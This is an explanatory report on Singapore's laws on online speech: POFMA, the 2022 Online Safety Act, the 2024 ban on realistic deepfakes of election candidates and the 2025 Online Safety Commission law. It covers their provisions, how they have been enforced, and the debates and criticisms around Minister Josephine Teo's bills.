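# Josephine Teo and Singapore's Laws on Election Deepfakes and Online Harms

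## Josephine Teo's role and the speech laws already in force

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister in charge of media and digital policy, introduced three bills on online content that Parliament passed between 2022 and 2025. The Online Safety (Miscellaneous Amendments) Act of November 2022 (the 2022 Act) extended broadcasting law to social media services. The Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act, or ELIONA, passed in October 2024, bans realistic digital fakes of election candidates. The Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act, or OSRAA, passed in November 2025, created the Online Safety Commission, which has handled victims' reports since 29 June 2026.

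Ministers had wide powers over online speech before any of these laws existed. The most contested come from the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019 (POFMA), which lets a minister order a correction to a statement the minister considers false.

### Teo's ministry and its neighbours

Teo became Minister for Communications and Information in May 2021, after three years as Manpower Minister. Her ministry was renamed the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) in 2024. She still held the post in mid-November 2026, according to the broadcaster CNA's *Singapore to safeguard access to critical AI infrastructure* (2026).

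Her ministry oversees the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the media regulator. IMDA licenses broadcasters and newspapers, and its powers also cover theatre. In June 2025 the authorities pulled a play by the theatre company Wild Rice a day before it was due to open, and IMDA said the production undermined the country's anti-drug stance. The *Joint Submission to the UN Universal Periodic Review* (2025), by the rights organisations CIVICUS and FORUM-ASIA, cites the case and describes IMDA's discretion over the media as excessive. IMDA also houses the POFMA Office, which issues correction orders on ministers' instructions.

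Two other ministries hold related powers. The Ministry of Home Affairs (MHA) administers the laws on foreign interference and online crime. Its minister, K. Shanmugam, also held the Law portfolio until May 2025 and stayed at Home Affairs in the July 2026 reshuffle (The Straits Times, *Changes in Singapore’s Cabinet*, 2026). The Ministry of Law, now under Edwin Tong, is responsible for the law on harassment. In practice, this division of responsibilities is not strict. When the MP Diana Pang asked in February 2026 how many orders against extremist content the government had made under the 2022 Act, Shanmugam answered rather than Teo (MHA, *Data on direction and order issuance for platform removal*, 2026).

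### How a bill becomes law

A minister introduces a bill at its first reading, without debate. At the second reading, usually some weeks later, the minister explains the bill, MPs debate its principles and the minister replies. Parliament then goes through the clauses in committee, where members can propose amendments, and holds a final vote at the third reading. An ordinary bill needs a simple majority. After that, a council checks it for discrimination against racial or religious minorities, the President assents, and the government chooses the date on which it takes effect. An urgent bill can go through all its readings in one day. The environment minister, Grace Fu, sought this for a tougher haze law in November 2026 (Lim, 2026, *Singapore proposes stronger investigative powers, stiffer penalties in expedited review*).

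The People's Action Party (PAP), which has governed since 1959, won 87 of the 97 elected seats in May 2025. One of those seats has been empty since July 2026, when an MP resigned and the party ruled out a by-election (AsiaOne's *Faishal Ibrahim's resignation* (2026) gives the party's reasons). The previous Parliament, in which the PAP had won 83 of 93 elected seats, passed the first two of Teo's laws. Because the PAP has such large majorities and a party whip, government bills are almost certain to pass.

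The opposition rarely changes a bill's text, but it can get a minister to say on the record what a vague phrase covers, or to promise to use a power sparingly. These statements have some legal weight, since Singapore's courts may consult a minister's second-reading speech when they interpret an Act. They are still weaker than an amendment, and a later minister could read the words more broadly without breaking a promise they had made themselves.

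### How POFMA works

A case can start with a complaint. The POFMA Office has had an online form for reporting suspected falsehoods since 2021, as MDDI (2025) told Leong Mun Wai of the opposition Progress Singapore Party. A minister decides whether to issue an order, and any minister may do so. The recent orders listed in the POFMA Office's *Media Centre* came from the ministers for law, home affairs, and social and family development, among others. During an election campaign, senior civil servants exercise this power in ministers' place.

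The minister must be satisfied that someone has communicated a false statement of fact in Singapore and that a correction is in the public interest. No judge reviews the matter at this stage. The Act treats a statement as one of fact if a reasonable person would take it as a representation of fact. False statements include those that are misleading, false only in part, or false because of their context. The Act also defines the public interest broadly, to include public tranquillity, friendly relations with other countries, the outcome of elections and public confidence in the government.

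The usual order is a correction direction, which requires the recipient to post a notice saying that the statement is false, linking to the government's account of the facts, or both. The original post stays up unedited. Refusing is a criminal offence, and an individual faces up to 12 months in prison and a fine of up to S$20,000. The minister can also use a targeted correction direction to make a platform such as Facebook show the notice to every user who saw the post, or an access blocking order to make internet providers block the site.

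The minister for digital development may designate a site a "declared online location" once it has carried three different falsehoods that drew POFMA directions, all of which first appeared there within six months. The site must then carry a warning to readers, and its operator may not earn money from it. In practice, these restrictions last two years at a time. The ban on earnings probably hurts a small outlet that relies on donations more than any correction notice does.

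An appeal begins with the minister who gave the order. Only if the minister refuses to vary or cancel it can the recipient go to the High Court, and section 17 of the Act gives the court just three grounds for setting a direction aside:

- the recipient did not communicate the statement in Singapore;
- the statement is true, or is not a statement of fact;
- compliance is technically impossible.

The recipient of a correction direction normally has to comply during the appeal. A judge can overrule a minister on whether something is true, but the recipient cannot win a section 17 appeal by showing that the correction served no public interest, or that the post was fair comment on a matter citizens ought to discuss.

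### Who has received the orders

By 1 July 2026 ministers had used the Act in 92 cases, according to the POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026). One case can produce several orders.

| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Correction directions | 146 |
| Targeted correction directions (to platforms) | 39 |
| General correction directions (notices to all users or readers of a service) | 5 |
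| Access blocking orders | 5 |
| Access disabling orders (against declared online locations) | 3 |
| Online locations declared | 27 |
| Directions to stop communicating a falsehood | 0 |
| Directions to platforms to disable access to a falsehood | 0 |
| Account restriction directions | 0 |

The orders that Teo gave in September 2025 over posts by the American comedian Sammy Obeid were targeted correction directions, which attach a notice to a post and leave it up. CIVICUS and FORUM-ASIA, however, write that the government told Meta and X to remove the posts, and critics sometimes describe POFMA as a takedown law. Singapore does block whole sites that have defied an order. Asia Sentinel, a regional news site, has been unavailable there since 2023, and the academic site East Asia Forum was blocked in 2023 and again in 2025.

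The critics have a stronger case when they point to who receives the orders. Amnesty International's *Singapore* (2025) counts nine correction orders against Kenneth Jeyaretnam, leader of the small opposition Reform Party, by March 2025, more than anyone else had received, and seven against the Transformative Justice Collective, which campaigns against the death penalty, and its activists. CIVICUS and FORUM-ASIA also list the news sites The Online Citizen and The Independent Singapore, the magazine Jom, and Bloomberg as recipients. Teo's ministry designated The Online Citizen a "declared online location" in 2023 and did the same to the Collective's pages in December 2024.

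CIVICUS has said the law is used "overwhelmingly" against activists and critics. This cannot be settled from the official figures, which sort cases by type of order and not by recipient. But 21 of the 38 cases between 2020 and early 2023 concerned COVID-19, so "overwhelmingly" seems too strong for those years, although a post about the pandemic may come from a critic. The tabulation does not break down the other 54 cases by subject.

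Enforcement has become harsher since March 2026, partly because some correction orders now require a notice in print. On 23 March the Minister for Law ordered The Online Citizen to correct an article about the reappointment of the Attorney-General, both online and in a quarter-page notice in The Straits Times. According to CIVICUS Monitor's *Singapore* (2026), no minister had used the power to require a print notice before, and the space cost the publisher S$10,400. A second order requiring a print notice followed three days later.

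Two MPs from the Workers' Party, the largest opposition party, asked about this. Fadli Fawzi asked why a notice on the offending pages was not enough. MDDI (2026) began its reply with the general case for the law, that falsehoods spread quickly and can polarise societies and undermine public trust. Gerald Giam then asked what prevented the power from becoming a way to fine platforms by making them buy advertisements, and MDDI (2026) referred him to its answer to Fadli.

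The other change is that the authorities have now prosecuted someone under POFMA. On 11 March 2026 they charged Jay Ish'haq Rajoo, who had posted TikTok videos critical of the government, with three counts of communicating false statements of fact, two of defamation and one of promoting racial ill will. CIVICUS Monitor calls the false-statement charges the first under POFMA. They fall under section 7, which punishes people who knowingly spread harmful falsehoods with up to five years in prison, or ten if they used bots or fake accounts. Rajoo was charged even though he had complied with at least one earlier correction direction.

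Kokila Annamalai, a leader of the Transformative Justice Collective, refused to comply at all with an October 2024 POFMA order over her posts about the scheduling of a prisoner's execution. She responded with an article explaining why she would defy it. Prosecutors charged her on 23 April 2026. CNA's *Activist Kokila Annamalai contests charge of allegedly defying POFMA order* (2026) reports that by October she was contesting the charge in the first trial of its kind.

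### The other laws on online speech

The Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act 2021 lets the Home Affairs minister act against online campaigns run for foreign powers. It also lets the authorities designate people and groups as "politically significant", who must then disclose their foreign links. The rights groups Maruah and Think Centre became subject to the Act in 2023.

The Online Criminal Harms Act 2023 covers content tied to specified crimes, such as terrorism, drug offences and scams. The government can order a service or an individual to restrict such content if it reasonably suspects an offence, and for scams and malicious cyber activity it can act while the offence is still being prepared (Koh, 2026, *OSRA, OCHA, POHA*).

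Under the Protection from Harassment Act 2014, by contrast, victims of harassment, stalking or cyberbullying, online or offline, can themselves take the perpetrator to court.

### The rights groups' case and the government's reply

CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society organisations, rates Singapore's civic space as "repressed". Together with FORUM-ASIA, a network of 90 human rights organisations, it argues that the speech laws use terms too vague to limit how they are applied. Their main example is "public interest" in POFMA, and they say the foreign interference law covers almost any expression about politics or social justice. Amnesty International focuses more on ministers' discretion under POFMA, which it says "allows the government to dictate what is true and what is not". It adds that people who appeal have little to argue because the law has no public interest defence.

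Amnesty also calls the powers "unchecked", which is an overstatement because the law allows appeals to the High Court. It has a stronger case when it objects that ministers can rule on criticism of their own policies, that these rulings bind immediately, and that critics must then bear the trouble and cost of a lawsuit to overturn them.

It can also be hard to separate fact from opinion in a post. POFMA covers only statements of fact, but CIVICUS and FORUM-ASIA say that Jeyaretnam received orders for his "opinions". One of those orders was for alleging that the government deliberately raised the price of land. The authorities read Annamalai's posts as claiming that the state schedules executions arbitrarily and without regard for due process. Such claims about motive and fairness are partly checkable and partly judgement, and under POFMA the minister is the first to decide which part counts.

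The groups took their case to the UN Human Rights Council, where states review one another's human rights records every few years and make non-binding recommendations. At its previous review, in 2021, Singapore received 324 recommendations and accepted 210 in full or in part, by Amnesty's count. CIVICUS and FORUM-ASIA looked at the 19 recommendations on civil society. Singapore had accepted five, and the two groups judged that it had partly carried out one.

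Before the next review, in May 2026, Amnesty asked for the repeal of POFMA, while FORUM-ASIA urged states to recommend amending or repealing both POFMA and the foreign interference law in its statement to diplomats, *52nd session of the Universal Periodic Review*. According to CIVICUS Monitor, some states did call for overly restrictive laws, including POFMA, to be amended or repealed.

The government says it regulates little and for good reason. Sim Ann, Senior Minister of State for Home Affairs, told a public forum in June 2026 that policing everything online was not feasible and that the state concentrates on matters of national and public interest. *S'pore takes targeted approach to online regulation* (Tan, 2026) reports her saying that people may hold subjective views on many things, and that the problem arises when a statement of fact is contested and nobody validates it. Edwin Tong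 made a related argument about security that month, after the authorities had blocked posts aimed at Singapore's Indian community. He said a country has to respond firmly to people who try to split it (Devaraj, 2026, *Singapore must act firmly when others seek to divide it*).

Sim's distinction addresses the worry about opinions, but it does not explain why a minister should do the validating rather than, say, a court or an independent body. Amnesty presses this point hardest.

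These submissions contain little about Teo's own three laws. Amnesty discusses none of them in its submission. CIVICUS and FORUM-ASIA give the 2022 Act one paragraph in their chapter on free expression, objecting that its definition of "egregious content", the material IMDA can order blocked, is too vague. The chapter does not cover the deepfake ban. OSRAA had not yet passed when the groups filed their submissions in October 2025.

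## The 2022 Act on harmful social media content

The 2022 Act added a new part to the Broadcasting Act 1994 to cover "online communication services". The minister keeps the list of service types covered, which at first included only social media. A service counts as social media if its main purpose is to let people interact online and its users can share content on it, wherever the company is based. Under the Act, IMDA can order these services to block particular content for users in Singapore, and it can set binding rules for how the most widely used ones deal with harmful content in general.

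### Blocking orders

IMDA can order a block only if the content is "egregious". In the Act's text, which Singapore Statutes Online's *Amendment of Broadcasting Act 1994* reproduces, this means content that:

- advocates or instructs on suicide or self-harm;
- advocates or instructs on violence, cruelty, physical abuse, torture or other serious physical harm to human beings;
- advocates or instructs on sexual violence, or on coercion associated with sexual conduct;
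- depicts a child's nudity for a sexual purpose, or exploits it, in a way that reasonable persons would find offensive;
- advocates conduct that obstructs a public health measure in Singapore or results in a public health risk there, or is likely to;
- deals with race or religion in a way "likely to cause feelings of enmity, hatred, ill will or hostility" against different racial or religious groups, or contempt for or ridicule of them;
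- advocates or instructs on terrorism;
- belongs to any other category that IMDA prescribes by regulation, with the minister's approval.

The order, called a section 45H direction, identifies the content and sets a deadline. The service must then disable access for users in Singapore or stop content from reaching certain accounts there. The post can stay up elsewhere. A service that fails to comply faces a fine of up to S$1 million, plus up to S$100,000 for each day the offence continues after conviction. IMDA can also tell internet providers to block the whole service, and a provider that doesn't can be fined S$20,000 a day, up to S$500,000. Services and internet providers both have a defence if they did everything reasonably practicable.

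The Act does not cover text messages, one-to-one voice calls, internal business tools or services that carry only private communication. On social media, IMDA cannot issue a direction about private or domestic messages. Whether a chat group is private depends on factors such as its size, who can join and how the members know each other. A login page or subscription fee does not make it private.

Under the Act, a service or an internet provider can appeal to the minister, but the person who wrote the post cannot. The Act also protects a service from liability for complying, if it does so carefully and in good faith.

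### Codes of practice

IMDA can also designate a service, taking into account its effect on people in Singapore, and require it to follow a code of practice. A code may require the service to have systems that keep harmful content away from users, especially children. It may also require audits at the company's expense, risk assessments and cooperation with approved researchers.

IMDA can impose a penalty of up to S$1 million for a breach without going to court, after giving the company at least 14 days to respond. Alternatively, it can order the company to fix the problem. Ignoring that order is an offence with the same maximum fines as ignoring a blocking direction. The duty to follow a code does not give users a right to sue.

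### Teo's case for the bill

Teo (2022) opened *Second Reading Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo* with two surveys, in which she saw a sizeable gap between how safe Singaporeans felt online and offline. Her ministry had polled 1,053 residents online that June, and almost 80% were concerned about online harms. In a 2020 Gallup report, 97% said they would be comfortable walking alone at night.

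The two surveys are only loosely comparable because one measured concern about a problem and the other measured people's own comfort. A parent may worry a lot about what children see on TikTok and still feel quite safe using it. Another result of the June poll better supports her decision to target social media. About three in five users had come across harmful content there, a higher share than on shopping sites, search engines or news sites.

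Teo argued that IMDA could already deal with harmful websites, but that the biggest social media companies operated from abroad and fell outside the Broadcasting Act. She cited a post from early in the pandemic that suggested using the Bible and the Quran as toilet paper. The platform left it up until IMDA stepped in. She also cited a 2021 poll that asked users of a smaller service to rank local female Islamic teachers sexually and promoted sexual violence against them. Her third example was Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old who took her own life after seeing thousands of posts about suicide and self-harm.

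IMDA had been asking platforms to remove such material "behind the scenes" for some time, so the bill partly gave legal force to an existing practice. Teo compared the codes to a fire code for buildings and the blocking orders to firefighters, who are needed when prevention fails.

She also gave MPs a handout on online safety laws, passed or proposed, in Britain, the European Union, Germany and Australia. Britain's was still a draft, as Teo pointed out later in the debate when an MP asked her to copy part of it.

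### What MPs asked

All 16 MPs who spoke supported the bill, including Gerald Giam and Leon Perera of the Workers' Party. MDDI's *Closing Speech by Minister Josephine at the 2nd Reading* (2022) gives Teo's answers to their questions, many of which were about why the bill didn't go further.

Three MPs asked why the Act excluded private messages. Teo cited privacy and said users could block or report the sender. But she added that labelling a group private "does not make it so", and that IMDA may treat a group as public if its owner lets in anyone who asks. Desmond Choo asked whether the fines were too low. Teo said they were comparable to those under POFMA and the foreign interference law, and that repeated penalties would also damage a company's reputation. When several MPs asked about a dedicated body such as an eSafety Commissioner, she said IMDA had the experience to do the job.

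Giam and Perera also asked whether the bill would cover intimate images shared without consent. Teo said it would largely cover the kinds of content they had in mind, pointing to the category on sexual violence, the planned rules on cyberbullying and the harassment law. The sexual violence category doesn't help much, because someone who posts an ex-partner's nude photograph has not obviously advocated sexual violence or given instructions on it. IMDA might therefore have no power to order a block.

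The same two MPs wanted assurances that the government would not use the law to curtail democratic rights. Teo replied that the bill limited the purposes for which IMDA could issue codes and respected the constitutional right to free speech. Giam suggested protecting journalistic content, as the British draft did. Teo declined, partly because anyone could claim to be a "citizen journalist", and said the bill was not meant to curb legitimate journalism. The Act does not include that assurance. It makes allowances for people who need to see egregious content for research, law enforcement or court proceedings, but not for reporters.

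### Doubts outside Parliament

Analysts had raised the difficulty of defining harmful content when the government introduced the bill in October. In *Singapore's online safety bill may be a double-edged sword, analysts say*, Sim and Lim quoted Carol Soon of the Institute of Policy Studies as saying that regulating online content would always be a "gargantuan task" because of the grey areas. Observers also thought the law might push companies to police themselves more, but that extensive state regulation could do harm as well as good. Teo accepted that there were grey areas, and told MPs that IMDA would consider context and would not treat a forum where people help each other through depression as harmful.

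The women's rights group AWARE (2022) welcomed the bill and worried mainly that it was too narrow. The group found the words "advocate" and "instruct" unclear and asked whether they would cover all sexual violence carried out through technology. The Act defines "advocate" as to counsel, promote, encourage or urge, but does not define "instruct". AWARE also wanted the bill to cover direct messages and set a fixed deadline for removals, such as Australia's 24 hours.

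Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, was more worried about excessive removal of content. After the vote, its Asia Pacific policy counsel, Sivaprakasam, set out the group's objections in *Singapore online safety bill must embed human rights*. She wanted the law and its codes to protect free expression explicitly, but did not call for repeal.

She argued that the definition of egregious content was vague enough to catch legitimate reporting or advocacy about race and religion. Her summary combines two parts of the definition, because the words "advocates or instructs" don't appear in the racial and religious category. That category is broader than she described, since it covers posts likely to cause ill will or ridicule even if they don't urge anyone to do anything and their authors intend no harm. Teo's promise to consider context would protect a news report only if IMDA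 kept to it. The power to add categories by regulation is even broader, since IMDA has to present the new rules to Parliament only after publishing them.

Sivaprakasam objected that short deadlines reward companies for removing content hastily without reviewing it. She warned against following Vietnam and India, which gave platforms 24 hours, or Indonesia, which gave as little as four. The Act sets no fixed limit, but Teo told MPs that the deadline for egregious content that could cause serious harm would generally be "within hours". That is also short, but IMDA's direction identifies the post to be removed, so the company has little reason to delete anything else. The short deadline mainly limits its time to object. Over-removal seems a bigger risk under the codes, where companies have to judge users' complaints themselves.

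Her complaint about appeals is well founded. They go to the minister, who also approves IMDA's regulations and decides which types of service the law covers. When Giam raised the issue, Teo answered that a company could challenge the minister's decision through judicial review. But in judicial review, a court considers whether the minister acted lawfully and fairly and does not decide again whether the post was egregious.

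Sivaprakasam called for public reporting of all takedown requests. The Act requires IMDA to announce which services it designates, but not which posts it orders them to block. IMDA has a page, *Directions served under section 64(5)(b) of the Broadcasting Act*, for serving orders on recipients it cannot identify or reach. The page listed no orders in February 2026, and it was not meant to be a full register.

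### Blocking since 2023

The Act took effect on 1 February 2023. That June, IMDA notified Meta of child sexual exploitation material, and Meta removed a page and a group within 24 hours (IMDA, 2023). IMDA also told internet providers to block a linked website. It presumably used its older powers for this, because the new blocking power applies only to a service that has failed to comply with a direction.

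As of February 2026, the government had issued no directions under the Broadcasting Act against radical, violent or extremist content. The Ministry of Home Affairs said platforms usually remove such material under their own rules. The ministry's answer doesn't cover the other categories of content, and there seems to be no public total of directions for those.

In two prominent cases involving race and religion in 2026, the authorities used the Online Criminal Harms Act instead. In March, police issued five directions to Meta over a video of a man stepping on the Quran, according to MHA's *Issuance of Disabling Directions under the Online Criminal Harms Act*. In June, the authorities blocked 14 posts about Singapore's Indian community, as MHA announced. So the category that most worried Access Now may have seen little use, though the government could still block such posts by treating them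 as suspected crimes.

### The codes in force

The Code of Practice for Online Safety for social media took effect on 18 July 2023. IMDA designated six services: Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X, YouTube and HardwareZone, a local forum. They have to limit users' exposure to six kinds of content: sexual content, violence, suicide and self-harm, cyberbullying, dangers to public health, and vice and organised crime. They must also proactively find and remove child abuse and terrorism material, act on users' reports in a "timely and diligent manner", and publish yearly safety reports.

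China Daily (2025) reported that a second code, for app stores, followed on 31 March 2025. It requires designated stores to check users' ages so that children cannot download unsuitable apps, according to IMDA's *Codes of Practice*. MDDI (2025) told the Workers' Party MP Louis Chua that IMDA can now also direct app stores to disable access to egregious content in apps, including games. Four MPs had asked about online gaming in the 2022 debate, when the bill covered only social media.

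### How IMDA tested the services

IMDA's *Online Safety Assessment Report 2024*, published in February 2025, checked whether the services did what the code required. Testers posing as ordinary users reported more than 1,000 posts that broke the services' own rules, then recorded whether each service acted and how long it took. The number per service ranged from 35 to 365, depending on how easily IMDA could find harmful posts connected to Singapore. IMDA then sent the companies the posts they had left up. The companies agreed that all of these posts broke their rules and removed them.

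IMDA repeated the test for IMDA's *Online Safety Assessment Report 2025*, which came out in March 2026.

| Service | Reports acted on, 2024 | Reports acted on, 2025 | Average time, 2024 | Average time, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 53% | 81% | 9 days | 4 days |
| HardwareZone | 89% | 93% | 3 days | 2 days |
| Instagram | 2% | 54% | 7 days | 4 days |
| TikTok | 39% | 25% | 5 days | 4 days |
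| X | 54% | 74% | 10 days | 5 days |
| YouTube | 46% | 68% | 5 days | 4 days |

Chia (2025) wrote in *More than half of reports of harm not dealt with* that, in the first round, companies initially failed to address more than half of legitimate complaints. The simple average of the six rates is about 47%, which is consistent with that summary, but Instagram's 2% lowers the average considerably. Facebook and X each acted on slightly more than half.

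The companies' own figures looked much better. X reported a median response time of about 15 hours, while IMDA found an average of 10 days. Both figures could be right if X handled most reports quickly but took weeks to handle some. TikTok said that 90.7% of the videos it removed after user reports came down within 24 hours, but that figure excludes videos it wrongly left up.

The test also covered only reports of posts that broke the rules, so a service could improve its score by deleting everything users complained about. The results don't show whether the improvement in 2025 came with more wrongful removals, the risk Access Now had warned of.

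Teo acknowledged in February 2025 that companies could respond faster, and slow responses later became part of the case for the Online Safety Commission. But she told the companies at a closed-door discussion, Chia reported, that the most significant finding for her was what children still saw. Test accounts registered to children could easily find hardcore pornography on X, for example. By the second assessment, this had become harder, and HardwareZone had replaced a simple age prompt with a check through Singpass, the national digital identity system. IMDA plans to extend age checks to all the designated services.

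The second assessment also led IMDA to send letters of caution on 31 March 2026, to X over child abuse material and to TikTok over terrorism content (Abu Hassan, 2026). IMDA had found 73 cases that X had failed to detect, up from 33 a year earlier, and 17 that TikTok had missed, up from none. The rise on X could partly reflect better searching by IMDA, which makes the same point about the companies' own removal figures. Both companies accepted the findings and promised changes. IMDA placed them under "enhanced supervision", with regular progress meetings, and required them to show results in their next safety reports, due on 30 June 2026.

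## The 2024 ban on deepfakes of election candidates

The 2022 Act covers a convincing fake of a politician only if the fake also falls into a category such as incitement to violence. In May 2024 He Ting Ru, a Workers' Party MP, asked what candidates could do about a deepfake released just before a vote. The answer, in the Leader of the Opposition's *Recourse for political candidates affected by deepfake or fake news* (2024), was a mix of remedies that depended on timing. The Returning Officer, who runs the election, could order the deepfake's removal on Polling Day and the day before it, when the law bans all online election advertising. Earlier in the campaign, a candidate could go to the police, use the harassment law or complain to the platform.

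ELIONA extended the Returning Officer's power over fakes to the whole campaign. The law applies to both parliamentary and presidential elections. It took effect on 22 January 2025, as The Star's *Singapore enforces law to tackle fake online election ads* (2025) reported.

### What the law bans

Teo (2024), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading*, listed four conditions. The ban applies only if the content meets all of them:

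- it is or includes online election advertising, which means online material that people can reasonably regard as intended to help or harm a party's or candidate's electoral prospects;
- someone generated or manipulated it digitally, whether with AI or with older techniques such as Photoshop, dubbing and splicing;
- it depicts a candidate saying or doing something that the candidate did not say or do;
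- it is realistic enough that some members of the public would reasonably believe it.

The change can be small. Parliament of Singapore's *Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill* (2024) gives the example of a clip that adds a long pause between two sentences a candidate did say. In another example, a candidate did promise to build public housing on a piece of vacant land, but the video moves the speech to a temple.

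The ban runs from the writ, which formally starts the election, to the close of polling. Until nominations close, it protects only people who have paid their election deposit and let the Elections Department publish their names. After that it protects every nominated candidate. Sharing, reposting or boosting a fake counts as publishing it.

Teo discussed harder cases in *Closing Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading* (2024). If someone writes a speech and uses AI to make a realistic video of a candidate reading it, the law bans the video. Labelling the video as AI-made does not exempt it, because viewers may miss the label and others can remove it before sharing the video.

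The ban allows cartoons and unrealistic memes, since a reasonable person would not think they were real. It normally allows beauty filters and lighting adjustments too. It also does not cover an AI-made podcast that discusses a candidate's past without depicting the candidate. Teo compared such a podcast to coffee-shop talk, which people tend to discount.

A fake celebrity endorsement is legal under ELIONA, however realistic it is, because the celebrity is not a candidate. Two MPs, Zhulkarnain Abdul Rahim and Vikram Nair, asked why. Teo said it would be hard to decide who was influential enough for the law to cover, especially as people can become prominent during a campaign. That is a fair drafting problem, but the law leaves out a type of fake that Teo herself considers dangerous. Her examples of election manipulation in *Remarks By Minister Josephine Teo at the Singapore Press Club Awards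 2025* (2025) included doctored videos in which Bollywood stars appeared to endorse parties in India.

### From complaint to court

The candidate shown in the fake normally starts a complaint by submitting an online request to the Returning Officer and declaring that the depiction is false. Officials rely heavily on this declaration because the government often cannot know what a candidate said in private. They then test the file with tools such as AlchemiX, which compares a suspect recording with the speaker's real voice. Teo would not describe all the tools, in case people used the information to evade detection.

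Other candidates and members of the public can also report a fake, including one that flatters its subject. The Returning Officer will still ask the person depicted for a declaration, but can act without one if other reliable evidence shows the content is false.

If the complaint is valid, the Returning Officer issues a corrective direction to the platform, an internet provider or the person who posted the deepfake. The direction can require the recipient to remove the content, block it in Singapore or limit its spread. Teo expected recipients to comply within hours and promised that the authorities would notify the public of directions.

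Anyone who thinks a direction is wrong must first take their evidence to the Returning Officer, and can then apply for judicial review. This remedy is weak because campaigns can be short. Singapore's law requires only nine days of campaigning between nomination and polling, according to *Parliamentary Elections, 3 May 2025* by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy. If the Returning Officer removed a genuine clip in the last week, a court would probably not restore it before people voted.

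### Penalties and exemptions

| Who | Offence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Publishing a banned fake | S$1,000 fine, 12 months in prison, or both |
| Social media service | Ignoring a corrective direction | S$1 million fine |
| Anyone else | Ignoring a corrective direction | S$1,000 fine, 12 months in prison, or both |
| Candidate | Knowingly making a false declaration | S$2,000 fine, a bar on being elected, and possible loss of a seat already won |

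People who shared a fake have a defence if they can prove that they neither knew nor had reason to believe it was false. The ban also exempts private or domestic messages, such as those in a family chat, but not posts in a large Telegram channel open to strangers. The test for chat groups is much the same as under the 2022 Act.

The other main exemption covers news published by authorised news agencies, so that they can show the public what a fake looks like. An unauthorised website or a blogger who reposts a fake to debunk it may not be protected. The defence for unwitting sharers would not help them either, because they know the content is fake.

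### Teo's case for the ban

Teo began with examples from two foreign elections. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which a fake Joe Biden voice discouraged them from voting in the Democratic primary. In Slovakia in 2023, a fake recording of a politician discussing election rigging spread just before the country's pre-election "silence period". The politician had led in the polls but lost the election, though Teo said nobody could be certain whether the recording caused his defeat.

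*Elections Integrity of Online Advertising (Amendment) Bill* (He, 2024) also cited the Slovak case, but added that political scientists had generally concluded that the fake alone did not cause the defeat. The case still suits Teo's purposes better than the Biden fake, which was a phone call, because ELIONA covers only online material and people posted the Slovak recording online.

She then showed MPs a deepfake video of herself chatting about a busy day and a cup of coffee. One person had made it in an hour with easily accessible software. The video supported her argument about cost better than her statistics did. She said deepfake incidents had tripled in a year in India and grown more than fifteenfold in Indonesia and sixteenfold in South Korea. Those figures come from Sumsub, which sells identity checks and fraud detection and so benefits from alarm about deepfakes. As Teo quoted them,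 they also cover deepfake incidents in general, not specifically those of candidates.

The government had considered banning all political deepfakes during elections. Teo told MPs that South Korea bans every campaign video with AI-generated content for 90 days before a vote, and that Brazil bans synthetic election propaganda. She decided against such a broad ban because some uses of AI, such as improving the background of campaign material, do not mislead anyone about a candidate. A fixed period before the vote would also not work in Singapore, because nobody knows the date of Polling Day until the writ is issued.

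Teo's description makes the South Korean law sound broader than it is. The legal scholar Lasse Schuldt explains in Verfassungsblog's *Every Fake You Make* (2024) that the law covers only material that is difficult to distinguish from reality. Unlike Singapore's law, however, it doesn't require the material to misrepresent a candidate. Violations carry up to seven years in prison.

Several MPs asked how realistic a fake had to be. Teo admitted that this was "not an exact science". The government chose a low threshold, belief by "some members of the public", because people differ in what they find credible. She said that most people might laugh at a video of the Prime Minister giving investment tips, but that MPs had all met residents who fell for such scams. She also pointed to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 as a case where a false belief held by a small part of society led to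 violence.

### Objections and replies

As with the 2022 Act, every MP who spoke supported the bill. He Ting Ru objected mainly to the exemptions. She argued that news outlets could report on a fake without reproducing it, and that readers who only skim headlines and images might take the fake for real. She also worried about a "two-tier media landscape" and asked who would hold the exempt outlets to account.

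Teo replied that she was "slightly puzzled", because He also wanted short educational videos about deepfakes, which would probably have to show some. She compared the exemption to reports on scams that reprint the scammers' messages. She answered the point about reproduction but not the one about accountability, except to mention the agencies' duty to report fairly and accurately.

He also worried about private messaging, because the Slovak recording had spread widely on Telegram. Teo's test for large open groups partly addresses this. A fake forwarded through many small family chats would still be exempt, though the Returning Officer could act against copies on public sites.

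He also asked about "positive deepfakes", such as videos from India in which politicians appear to speak languages they don't know. Teo said it made no difference whether a fake helped or hurt the candidate. A Singaporean candidate who used AI to make a realistic video of themselves campaigning in Tamil would therefore seem to risk breaking the law, even if the translation was accurate.

When Yip Hon Weng and other MPs asked for assurances of impartiality, Teo said the same criteria and dates applied to every candidate, and officials would not assess which party a fake favoured. These safeguards do not cover who applies the rules. The Prime Minister, who also leads a party contesting the election, appoints the Returning Officer, and in 2025 IMDA, which is under Teo's ministry, acted as Assistant Returning Officer. Still, the Returning Officer has less discretion than a minister does under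 POFMA, because the officer has to decide whether a particular recording is false, not whether a correction would serve the public interest.

Hany Soh raised the opposite problem, the "liar's dividend", in which a politician can dismiss real footage as fake once deepfakes are common. In Chin's *Bill to combat deepfakes during election timely despite challenges* (2024), Carol Soon of the Institute of Policy Studies gave an example from Turkey, where a real compromising video of a candidate was said to be a deepfake. Teo answered that officials would test the footage themselves and that a candidate who lied could lose their seat. That should deter false requests to the Returning Officer, but a candidate could still tell reporters that a genuine clip is AI-made without ever filing a declaration.

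Schuldt's criticism was more fundamental. He wrote that earlier laws on false news in the region mostly required a likelihood of harm to some public interest, whereas this one punishes the fake itself. He expected it to have a chilling effect and to provide a basis for more removals. He overstates the law's scope in saying it covers every election-related deepfake, since fakes of celebrities, for example, are exempt. But the bill's illustration of the added pause supports his main point, because prosecutors would not have to show that the pause could change anyone's vote.

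Without naming Schuldt, Teo gave MPs a reason for leaving out a harm test: nobody can know in advance how much a fake will alter an election. Because the campaign is so short, having to prove likely harm might well delay action until after the vote. This argument supports quick removal better than it supports prison sentences, since a court could decide on those later with more evidence.
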